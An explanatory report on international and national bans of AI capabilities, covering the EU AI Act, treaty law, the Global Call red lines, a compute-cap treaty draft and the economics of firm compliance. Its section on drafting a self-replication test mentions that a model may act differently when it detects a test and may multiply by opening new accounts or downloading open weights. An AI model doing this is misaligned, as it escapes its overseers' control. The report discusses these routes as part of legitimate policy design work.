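# Bans on AI capabilities made without the firms that build them

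## What is a ban on an AI capability, and how does it reach a firm?

A ban on an artificial intelligence (AI) capability is a rule against building, owning, selling or using AI systems that can do a particular thing. Legislatures, international bodies, scientists and campaign groups have proposed bans on weapons that choose their own targets, on software that turns an ordinary photograph into a sexual image, and on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outdo people at nearly every mental task. Most of the people who write these rules do not build the systems, and the few companies that do have often not agreed to the rules. People disagree about whether such bans change what the companies do. Money and politics affect the answer, but it depends first on the simpler legal matter of what the rule forbids and whether it binds a company in another country.

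### Capability bans and use bans

A capability ban forbids building or possessing an AI system that can do a certain thing, whatever it is used for. A use ban forbids selling or using AI for a certain purpose but still allows systems capable of it to exist.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, contains a clear use ban. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's federal regulator for the Act, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track whether its staff are angry. A therapist may use similar software, because the ban applies only at work and in education, and even there it has an exception for medical and safety reasons. The developer therefore does not have to remove the capability from its software. Inspectors can check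 compliance by looking at call centres and classrooms, reading sales contracts and taking complaints from employees.

A rule that nobody may build an AI able to copy itself to new computers would be a capability ban. Having the ability would breach the rule, even if the system never left a locked laboratory. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an essay by a group of researchers and technologists, includes a similar but milder rule. A red line is a limit on AI behaviour or use that, in its proponents' view, no one should ever cross. This one forbids a system to replicate itself without authorisation, so a system that had the ability but never used it would not breach the rule.

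Where a regulator has to look depends on whether a ban covers a use or an ability. Use leaves evidence outside the firm, such as customers, invoices and victims, but an ability may leave none. To find an ability, someone has to monitor the model's training and test it before release. Even the developer may be unsure of the result, because general-purpose models pick up skills that no engineer set out to give them. The World Economic Forum essay draws a similar contrast: authorities would typically enforce limits on human use with penalties after the fact, while limits on a system's own behaviour may also require design rules in advance. The essay acknowledges that some of these limits are hard to define. Whether advice about a weapon of mass destruction counts as real help depends on what the user already knows and intends, which a regulator can't assess when testing a model that has no users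 yet.

Some rules fall between the two types. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act will prohibit AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the prohibition covers systems designed for this purpose and also systems from which anyone could foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such images because reasonable safeguards are missing. A company that sells a general image generator can therefore be in breach even if it never intended this use. It may keep the underlying ability as long as it effectively restricts access to it. A regulator enforcing this rule has to test the product as well as monitor customers, but it doesn't have to inspect the company's laboratory.

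The wording also determines who can breach a ban. Most of the Act's prohibitions cover both selling and using a system. The Bundesnetzagentur points out that the one on live facial recognition by police in public places covers only use, so whoever operates the cameras commits the breach, not the firm that sold the software.

### Which instruments can bind a firm

Bans come in several legal forms, but only national or regional law binds a firm directly. The AI Act, for example, is an EU regulation, a type of law that applies to companies in every member state without a further national statute.

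The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), reproduced on Overheid.nl, defines a treaty as a written agreement "concluded between States", which excludes companies. A firm can lobby at a treaty conference, but it cannot ratify the treaty, and the treaty puts duties on governments.

Political declarations create no legal duty for anyone. In the autumn of 2026, twenty countries and the EU called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column by a technology policy adviser. The column cites cyberspace as a precedent. A UN expert group that first met in 2004 agreed on eleven norms of state behaviour in 2015. The General Assembly endorsed them, but they remain voluntary. The columnist thinks such norms still do some good by building habits of consultation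 and a common language. Those benefits concern governments and give no reason to expect a company to drop a product.

A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity. It is legally binding if a legislature orders it, but if a scientific society or a campaign group asks for one, a firm can ignore the request without breaking any rule.

### Absent, consulted or signed up

A firm may have no part in making a ban, may give officials its opinion but have no vote, or may sign the ban. In this report, an "outside firm" is any firm that has the banned capability and did not agree to the ban, whether it was absent or officials overruled it.

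Many real bans belong to the middle case, and the AI Act is an example. The Council, made up of member governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the elected Parliament settled its own in June 2023. European Sources Online records an informal agreement between the two in December 2023, then formal votes by the Parliament in March 2024 and the Council in May. Companies had no vote at any stage. The new rule on intimate images followed the same process. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release gives the final count as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions.

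Firms have no vote on a law but can still influence it, even if they are hardly consulted on the part that bans their product. The Parliament adopted the image ban in a package that also postponed other parts of the Act, and the European Commission says its proposal for amendments came out of consultations in 2025 that revealed difficulties in applying the law. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, complains that the outcome "emboldens industry lobbying". EDRi also objects that legislators rushed the image ban through and bypassed the Act's own procedure for adding prohibitions, which suggests that there may have been little consultation on that clause.

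It is common for every firm to sign a pledge. In September 2026, technology executives accepted a voluntary accord at the White House. According to an Indian Express column, their companies will monitor their models internally, set up a team to check that monitoring, and submit to outside auditors and independent board oversight. All four pledges concern how a company supervises its work, and none, as the column describes them, forbids a capability.

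### From treaty to firm

An international ban reaches a company in several stages, and the Vienna Convention sets the default rules for most of them. States first adopt a text. At a conference, this takes a vote of two thirds of those present unless they choose another rule. A state may then sign the treaty. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to its terms, but the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. The state consents to the treaty's duties by ratifying it. Once the treaty is in force for the state, the state is a party and must perform the treaty in good faith across its entire territory. It cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

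A treaty binds governments. To bind companies, each government that joins normally has to pass its own law that names the forbidden act, sets a penalty and gives some authority the power to investigate. A state that ratifies the treaty but never passes such a law is in breach, and its companies may have no rule to obey.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that the state must accept any duty expressly and in writing (United Nations, 1980). However many states ratify a ban, then, their ratification cannot oblige another state to close a laboratory.

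Its companies can still come under foreign law when they trade abroad. A state may regulate what people sell on its territory, wherever the seller comes from, and a party to a treaty can use that power to carry it out. The AI Act rests on the same power. Under the scope clause, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* reproduces as amended in 2026, the Act applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, whether the provider is in the Union or in a third country. It also applies to providers abroad when people in the Union use the output of their systems. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that free systems count too if they are supplied in the course of a commercial activity. None of this conflicts with Article 34, because the firm's duty comes from the law of the market it entered, and its home state, where it is incorporated and does its main work, still has no duty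 under the treaty.

The same clause has large gaps. The Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* that the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system goes on the market, nor systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even a laboratory inside the EU may therefore build a system that it could not lawfully sell there. EDRi adds that firms can still export prohibited systems from the EU. A state that wanted a true capability ban would have to forbid development itself, which the AI Act does not do.

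### Sixty states and one firm

Suppose that sixty states ratify a treaty against AI that can copy itself to new computers. Each passes a law that forbids building, holding, selling or running such a system on its territory, and each law also has a market clause like the one in the AI Act. Only one firm in the world can build such a system, and its home state has not joined the treaty.

| What the firm does | Do the sixty states' laws reach it? | Why |
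|---|---|---|
| Trains and tests the system at home | No | The work takes place outside the parties' territory, and the home state has no duty to stop it |
| Uses the system in its own offices at home | No | As above, unless the firm sends the output to users in a party |
| Sells it to its own army, or to customers in other non-party states | No | No party's market is involved |
| Sells or gives access to customers in a party | Yes | The firm is supplying the system on that party's market |
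| Runs it in a data centre in a party | Yes | The party's law covers its whole territory |
| Publishes the model for anyone to download | In part | Supply in the parties is a breach, but a penalty does not recall the copies |

The sixty states wrote a capability ban, but for this firm it works only as a use ban. The firm may build the system, keep it and run it at home, but may not sell it in those states. The easiest way to comply is geofencing, which means withholding a product in some territories while offering it in others.

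How much sixty governments gain by driving a product out of their markets depends on the harm. If the product is an app that makes sexual images, they remove much of what they object to within their own borders. They gain very little if it is a system that copies itself from computer to computer, because a copy that escaped from the firm's servers in its home country could reach a machine in any of the sixty states, even if the product had never been available there.

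A state with legal jurisdiction over a firm also needs ways to verify compliance and enforce the rule. Verification means checking whether the firm is following the rule without relying only on its word. The sixty states have no right to send inspectors into a non-party's laboratories. Enforcement means penalizing a firm that breaks the rule or making the breach impossible. If a firm sells over the internet to customers in a party state but has no office, staff or bank account there, a court in that state can fine it but may never collect.

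### Where frontier capability lies

The imagined case is close to how the technology is actually distributed. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, come almost entirely from the United States and China. The Indian Express columnist considers China the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) lists the American companies behind the White House accord as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The first five develop leading models, and Nvidia mainly sells the chips they depend on. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Xiaomi, whose models VentureBeat compared in *'Better than DeepSeek'* (September 2026).

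Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in accepting limits that others draft. Neither signed the twenty-country call, and at the UN Security Council the American president's science adviser rejected any centralised international control of AI. The Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), a South African opinion piece, attributes this to rivalry, arguing that Washington fears binding limits would hold back its firms while China advances, and that Beijing has strategic reasons to resist rules that other states have shaped. It adds that most African and other developing countries use frontier models without producing them, and may carry a disproportionate share of the risk.

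Concentration leaves the states outside with few firms to watch, but if just two governments refuse to join a treaty, nearly every frontier laboratory is beyond its reach. Chinese developers also release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. According to the Indian Express column, such models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. A state that bans one of them can punish a local business for using it, but the developer cannot withdraw the copies already downloaded.

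### What an outside ban can still act on

A ban can still put pressure on a firm by three routes when the firm's home state stays out. The first is law and markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for the middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China that have economic or diplomatic weight. LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. They propose that these states open their combined markets only to firms that accept testing before deployment and independent audits. This goes further than an ordinary sales ban because it uses access to customers to influence what a firm does in the laboratory before release. It works only if the firm values those customers more than its freedom to develop as it likes.

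A second way to reach a firm is to restrict its inputs. Training a frontier model takes advanced chips, data centres, electricity and a lot of money, and some of these come from outside the firm's home state. A party to the ban can forbid its own companies to provide them. This rule binds only people within the party's jurisdiction, so it needs no consent from the firm or its home state. Unlike a sales ban, it can restrict the building of a model. It works only if the parties control an input that the firm cannot buy elsewhere.

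The last route is reputation. A ban may lead customers, employees, investors or voters in the firm's home state to see a practice as illegitimate, and the firm may give up the practice to keep their goodwill. This pressure requires neither a treaty nor jurisdiction, so a scientific society or a campaign group can use it just as a government can.

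## Which bans exist or are proposed, and what do they forbid?

As of late November 2026, no binding international ban on a frontier AI capability is in force. The EU's prohibited practices come closest, because they bind companies in 27 countries, but they mostly ban uses and do not restrict research. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign for international prohibitions, lists several other agreements. The Council of Europe has opened a treaty on AI for signature, but it is technology-neutral and singles out no capability. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, have called for a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance by AI in a non-binding recommendation. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed, without a treaty, that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. A year later the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof,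 asked the UN General Assembly for a legally binding agreement on that point, according to WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025). Talks on autonomous weapons have not brought a treaty into force either.

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons forbid parties from making these weapons by any means, including with the help of an AI model. They do not limit the model itself.

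Everything else is a proposal. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the Global Call in September 2025 and still run it. A public statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence but included no treaty language. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published a complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. In September 2026 a group of national leaders issued a joint appeal, which appears in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). American lawmakers presented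 a bill against superintelligence the same week, as reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). In November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged countries to set up AI safety safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

| Text | Who adopted or proposed it | What it forbids | Does it bind anyone? | Part that firms had |
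|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU prohibited practices, from February 2025 | The EU's Council and Parliament | Certain uses, such as inferring employees' emotions | Yes, anyone who supplies or uses such systems in the EU | Officials consulted them; they had no vote |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | CeSIA, The Future Society and over 300 prominent people | Nothing yet; ten sample prohibitions | No | Some senior staff signed as individuals, and one developer signed as an organisation |
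| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | MIRI researchers | Large training runs, research towards superintelligence, large unmonitored stocks of chips | No | None; the parties would be states |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission | Nothing; the leaders want testing and oversight | No | None signed; one of the three requests concerns them |
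| Sanders bill, September 2026 | Members of the US Congress | Superintelligence, permanently | Only if it becomes law | They would have no vote |
| Guterres's appeal, November 2026 | The UN Secretary-General | Nothing; he wants a framework within a year | No | None; he addressed states |

Even a ban with absolute wording can be unenforceable. Enforcement depends on whether someone can detect a breach before it causes harm, who does the measuring, and whether the definition goes out of date as the technology changes. The EU's ban on AI that reads employees' emotions does well on all three: national inspectors can check workplaces for the software, and what counts as a workplace will be the same in ten years. The proposals for frontier models do less well by the same criteria.

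### Ten sample red lines and a deadline

The signatories of the Global Call urge governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The organisers offer ten examples of what an agreement might prohibit but endorse none of them, because they think scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions. Six of the examples limit what people may do with AI:

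- handing nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to an AI system;
- killing with weapons that lack meaningful human control and clear human accountability;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- deceiving users into thinking that they are dealing with a human;
- generating child sexual abuse material, or enabling hidden or manipulative interactions with minors;
- manipulating large populations with systems that persuade better than human experts.

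The other four limit the systems:

- the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure;
- the deployment of systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction;
- the development or deployment of systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation;
- the development of systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

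Only the lines on self-replication and shutdown cover development, so only those two are capability bans. Under the line on weapons of mass destruction, a firm could build and keep a model that helps design a nerve agent, as long as it never deployed the model.

Some of the wording makes early detection nearly impossible. A persuasive system breaches its red line only if it "demonstrably" outdoes experts and someone also uses it to manipulate large populations, so a breach can't be detected until the manipulation has begun. The line on cyberattacks would cover systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws systematically faster than defenders can patch them. This standard stays useful as defenders' speed changes, but an inspector can't tell whether a model crosses the line by testing it alone before release, because the answer depends on how quickly thousands of other organisations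 install updates.

The organisers suggest giving the job of measuring AI capabilities to national regulators with powers to license and audit, and to an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Developers currently do this themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define dangerous capabilities in their own policies, and the organisers acknowledge that someone would have to harmonise and strengthen those definitions.

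The campaign has some support within the firms. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, as did Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. Their signatures commit only them, not their employers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, signed as an organisation, but it agreed only to a general request for red lines, so it has not accepted any of the ten.

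The deadline was too early for the organisers' own plan. They hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva would define a set in July. By December, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would launch them. Even if every step had succeeded, treaty talks would have been starting at about the time the agreement was supposed to be operating. By mid-2026 the campaign had made contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops.

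Seven companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's complaint that the Call lacks means of enforcement. On 24 November, Guterres asked countries for a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year, or by November 2027. The Global Call's deadline was then five weeks away, and nothing suggests that governments will meet it. Guterres also asked for less than the Global Call does, since a framework for managing risks need not prohibit anything.

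### What twenty countries asked for

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models is the work of Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, who published it on 21 September 2026. Its signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
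2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

None of this is a ban. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek report, states that the organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown or a pause. It also describes Stubb's hope of bringing in the United States and China, and a request to stop would have made that harder.

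The text contains nothing that a firm could breach. The testing is "mandatory", but the signatories name nobody who would compel it. They set no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and create no agency. Even if states built the proposed institution and a model crossed a threshold, the only consequence in the text is a meeting at which governments might or might not decide to halt the model. The requests could still matter to a later ban, because most of the Global Call's red lines would need independent evaluators with access to models.

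Reports disagree about how many countries signed. The published list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Finnish announcement, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the same total. InfoCom reported 22 countries, but that is the number of signatures. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Either counting Finland twice or including a late signature would explain the difference, since the text remains open to other leaders. The absences matter more than the count. Besides the United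 States and China, Stanciuc lists the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed.

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a world agreement is too slow, because it takes years to negotiate while companies carry on. He would rather see the EU and the American government enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. Those laws do bind firms today, and would apply to a company whose model breaks into someone's network or whose product is unlawful in Europe. But they would not stop a company from training a more dangerous model, because neither hacking law nor the AI Act forbids that.

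### A cap on training compute

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would forbid superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers can show that they know how to make it safe. Since nobody can measure how close a model is to superintelligence, the treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, which can be counted. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a similar treaty in 2023, with a global cap on compute as its main provision.

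The MIRI draft would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need approval from the treaty authorities, who would also monitor the run. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but no one could train a new one with that much compute.

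A limit on hardware supports the limit on training. Only monitored sites may hold computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Sixteen of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. If a cluster of that size ran at half its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, it would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. It would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week but need about two years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden laboratory could therefore evade the approval rule quite easily but would find it much harder to break the outright prohibition in secret.

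Inspectors could check compliance with this proposal more easily than with any of the others. A training run can breach the limit before the model is finished, and the operation count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the model can do. Inspectors with physical access to the chips would measure the count, and the United States and China could each check it independently.

The definition, however, goes out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, it falls to a quarter in about fifteen months. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used four times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so by the spring of 2026 a developer could have trained its equal without exceeding the cap. After a little over four years, a run just under 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would match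 what 10²⁴ FLOP had produced at the start. The authorities could keep lowering the thresholds, but Scher and colleagues warn that this would eventually require monitoring ordinary home computers, which they consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban some research as well. Their draft treaty would prohibit work on algorithms that advances general AI towards superintelligence, and work that would undermine the treaty's verification. It would still allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They say they dislike restricting research, but if ability comes from both compute and algorithms, as they assume, a limit on one alone lets developers advance through the other. The research ban is less precise than the compute cap, because it takes judgement to decide whether a paper on more efficient training is a step towards superintelligence or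 a way to save electricity, and often it is both. They hope to manage this partly by monitoring people, since they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the relevant skills, and partly by allowing medium-sized training runs to use only approved methods.

Another weakness is that a cap on training does not limit how long a model computes when it answers a question, and some recent models improve by computing for longer. The paper said in late 2025 that its limits would be enough if governments adopted them at once, but that delay could change this.

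The draft differs from most bans that outsiders propose in who is expected to join. The United States and China would found the coalition and sit on its executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. The authors expect most countries to follow, either to gain access to AI infrastructure and security or to avoid sanctions. The coalition would start with export controls on chips against states that refuse, and could go as far as disrupting a project. Companies would have no say, but nearly all of the leading ones would be based in member states, so national laws could apply to their laboratories.

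The plan needs the two governments least inclined to accept it. Scher and colleagues admit that neither was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They also accept that the treaty would give up America's technological lead, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think such abuse would be less likely than under the alternative, in which a handful of people might control a superintelligence. Only people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon will find that comparison persuasive, because those who doubt it is coming will see the treaty's drawbacks and little benefit.

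### A bill in the firms' home state

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers presented on 23 September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. It would not require any foreign government's agreement. Most frontier developers are American companies, so a federal statute would apply where they train their models, and they couldn't comply by withdrawing a product from one market. Companies that oppose the law would be subject to a ban they hadn't agreed to, enforced by their own government. Until Congress enacts it, the bill, like the Global Call, has no legal force.

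An American ban would also not bind Chinese developers. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A supporter of the bill could answer that an American law would make a treaty with China easier to negotiate, since the United States would be asking China to do only what it had already done itself. That may be so, but the law would have to stay in force for those six months.

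Scher and colleagues define "superintelligence" as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. This definition does not go out of date, because human ability is fairly stable. But if a statute used only this definition, the clearest evidence of a breach would be a finished superintelligence, which anyone who fears such a system would consider too late. The compute cap avoids this problem. To enforce a ban on superintelligence, the new department would have to act on some earlier sign, such as training compute, test scores, or the share of AI research that a company's models do themselves. The choice of sign, and of the level that triggers the ban, would determine most of what the law forbids.

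### Drafting a rule against self-replication

Red lines that sound far more concrete have the same problem. The Global Call's example on self-replication would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Unlike the World Economic Forum's milder version, this wording covers the ability itself, so it could in principle apply to a system before a copy escaped. The matter is also somewhat urgent, since the organisers cite forecasts published by Google DeepMind in 2024 that give a median date of 2027 for systems that can replicate and spread on the internet.

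An inspector cannot look at a model and see an ability. She can only set a task and watch what happens, so the rule has to name the task, the conditions and the result that counts as a failure. One possible version:

> Before a developer connects a new model to any computer outside a sealed test network, the inspectorate shall run the model 300 times in the standard test environment. It shall use a version without trained refusals and instruct it to start a working copy of itself on a machine that nobody has assigned to it. If any attempt succeeds, the developer may not connect the model.

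The number of attempts matters because a model may succeed only occasionally. If it succeeds once in every hundred attempts on average, the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so an inspector who stopped there would often pass it. After 300 attempts the chance falls to about 5 per cent. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would still pass a 300-attempt test about three times out of four, and a company that runs millions of sessions could see it succeed many times.

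This rule allows a breach to be detected before release and specifies who does the measuring, but it forbids much less than the original. It no longer bans development, because the inspectorate can only test a model that exists. Testing at intervals during training would catch the ability sooner, but the developer would already possess it by then. The rule also replaces "capable of" with "succeeded in our test", so it allows a model that fails the test but could manage the task with better tools or more time. A model might behave differently when it detects a test. The rule assumes that the network stays sealed, but the leaders who signed the September call noted that AI systems have recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained access to real systems.

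The clause on self-improvement no longer appears. Applying it would require deciding what counts as "significantly" and whether an engineer who approves a model's proposed changes with one click, without reading them, has given explicit authorisation, and no short test could settle either question.

"Replicating" has become narrower too. The test checks for a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a new machine. An agent could instead open another customer account with its developer and start more instances of itself there. Nothing would leave the company's servers, but the number of agents would grow without permission. If the inspectorate added this method to the test, it would also have to add each new method someone thought of, and the standard environment would need regular revision as ordinary computer systems changed.

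The rule may also forbid too much. Renting a server, installing software on it and keeping it running are routine jobs that customers want coding agents to do. For a closed model, the unusual step is getting hold of its own weights, which the developer guards. An open-weight model can download its weights from a public website, so almost any competent open-weight coding agent would fail the test, including many that nobody considers dangerous. The inspectorate could exempt open models, but they are the easiest to copy and impossible to recall.

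A drafter could regulate the data center instead of the model's ability to replicate itself. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the servers that hold them can send out no more than ten gigabytes a day, a full copy would take 100 days to send. An inspector can check that limit without running the model, and it still works when the model becomes more capable, as long as the model cannot remove the limit or drastically compress its weights. However, such a rule lets the developer build and keep a system that can replicate itself, which the original red line was meant to prevent, and it does nothing once a developer publishes the weights.

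## When does it pay a firm to obey?

A company that sells a banned capability can weigh what it would lose by obeying against what it would risk by carrying on. Gary Becker, an American economist, set out the general form of this calculation in a 1968 article, *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker 1974). He assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from the offence than from spending their time and resources on something else. In this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts by offending. The state can deter them by making punishment more likely or more severe.

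The theory may suit companies better than burglars, since companies employ people to make such calculations. But an outside firm, unlike a burglar, can also geofence, obeying the ban in the states that passed it and selling the capability everywhere else.

### Three options and their payoffs

Suppose a firm already has the capability and earns a yearly worldwide profit G from it, a share s of which comes from the banning states. Geofencing costs c a year, mostly for blocking users and maintaining a second version of the product. If the firm ignores the ban, the authorities catch and punish it with probability p. If caught, it pays a fine F and loses M, the profit on its other products in the states that shut it out.

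These figures are invented. The firm earns $2 billion a year from the capability, a quarter of it in the banning states, and geofencing would cost $0.1 billion. The authorities have an even chance of catching and punishing a breach. The fine is $4.2 billion, or 7 per cent (the AI Act's top rate) of the firm's $60 billion turnover. Exclusion would cost another $3 billion.

| Option | Yearly payoff | In billions of dollars |
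|---|---|---|
| Ignore the ban | G − p(F + M) | 2 − 0.5 × (4.2 + 3) = −1.6 |
| Geofence | (1 − s)G − c | 0.75 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.4 |
| Drop the capability everywhere | 0 | 0 |

The firm geofences. It gives up $0.6 billion a year, and the capability survives.

Fairly weak enforcement would produce the same result. Geofencing is better for the firm than ignoring the ban whenever the expected penalty, p(F + M), is more than the $0.6 billion that geofencing costs. Since F + M is $7.2 billion, a one-in-ten chance of punishment is enough, because it makes the expected penalty $0.72 billion. The firm does better by ignoring the ban if the chance is below about one in twelve.

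A higher fine can make up for a low chance of detection. In Becker's model, doubling the fine deters an offender who is indifferent to risk as much as doubling the chance of conviction does, and costs the state less. (Offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction, and those who avoid it respond more to the fine.) But legislatures usually cap fines on companies. If the chance of punishment were 5 per cent, this firm would obey the ban only if the fine were above $9 billion, or 15 per cent of turnover.

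A company that also sells phones or advertising in the banning states is much easier to deter, because it could lose that business. A small developer with no staff, assets or other products there has nothing else to lose, so M is zero. If the courts can't collect the fine either, it gains the full $2 billion by ignoring the ban.

No fine would make the firm in the example give up the capability altogether. Doubling F lowers the payoff from ignoring the ban to minus $3.7 billion, but a firm that geofences never pays the fine, so geofencing still earns $1.4 billion. The firm would drop the capability only if geofencing cost more than its remaining profit elsewhere. That would happen if the banning states made up more than 95 per cent of its market, or if geofencing cost more than $1.5 billion a year.

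### A firm that has yet to build

A firm is more likely to obey a ban that comes before the capability exists. Suppose that building the system would cost $1 billion, to be recovered from one year's profit. A firm that plans to geofence then expects to earn (1 − s) × 2 − 0.1 − 1, in billions of dollars. It refrains from building only if this is negative, which requires the ban to cover more than 45 per cent of the market (s > 0.45). Once the firm has spent the billion, it can't get the money back by stopping, so the threshold rises to the 95 per cent of the earlier example. If the firm expected three years of such profits, the ban would have to cover about 78 per cent of the market to stop it from building.

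Competition to be first raises the threshold further. Being first may have value apart from sales, for instance because the leader attracts the best engineers or can use the system to speed up its own research. If this is worth $0.5 billion, s must exceed 0.7 in the one-year case for the firm to obey. Each further $0.1 billion raises the threshold by five percentage points. If being first is worth more than $1.1 billion, the firm builds even when every customer lives in a banning state, because that value alone covers its costs.

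How much a firm can gain by defying a ban depends partly on the ban itself. If the ban keeps cautious companies out, those that carry on face less competition and have more to gain. A ban that binds every serious competitor at the same time removes most of the value of being first, so the threshold falls back towards 45 per cent. A coalition of banning states therefore needs to cover the firm's competitors as well as its customers.

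Europe alone would probably fall short of any of these thresholds. PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault* reports that Europe made up nearly 27 per cent of Apple's sales in the previous year. Europe's share of chatbot users may be larger. The Decoder's *Europe's AI paradox is record adoption that funds foreign ecosystems* cites an estimate that Europe has about twice as many monthly users of large language models (LLMs) as the United States. The estimate comes from the data firm Dealroom and from Prosus, an investor that wants more money to flow into European technology. But the number of users is a poor guide to profit. According to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and a little over 100 million paying subscribers, so only about one user in twelve pays.

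### The Brussels Effect

Companies sometimes change a product worldwide because of a law in one market. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels Effect when the law comes from the EU. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), she argued that the EU was the only jurisdiction able to exert such influence on its own across fields as different as privacy, competition and the environment. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* explains that the EU needs neither treaties nor sanctions for this because the influence works through markets.

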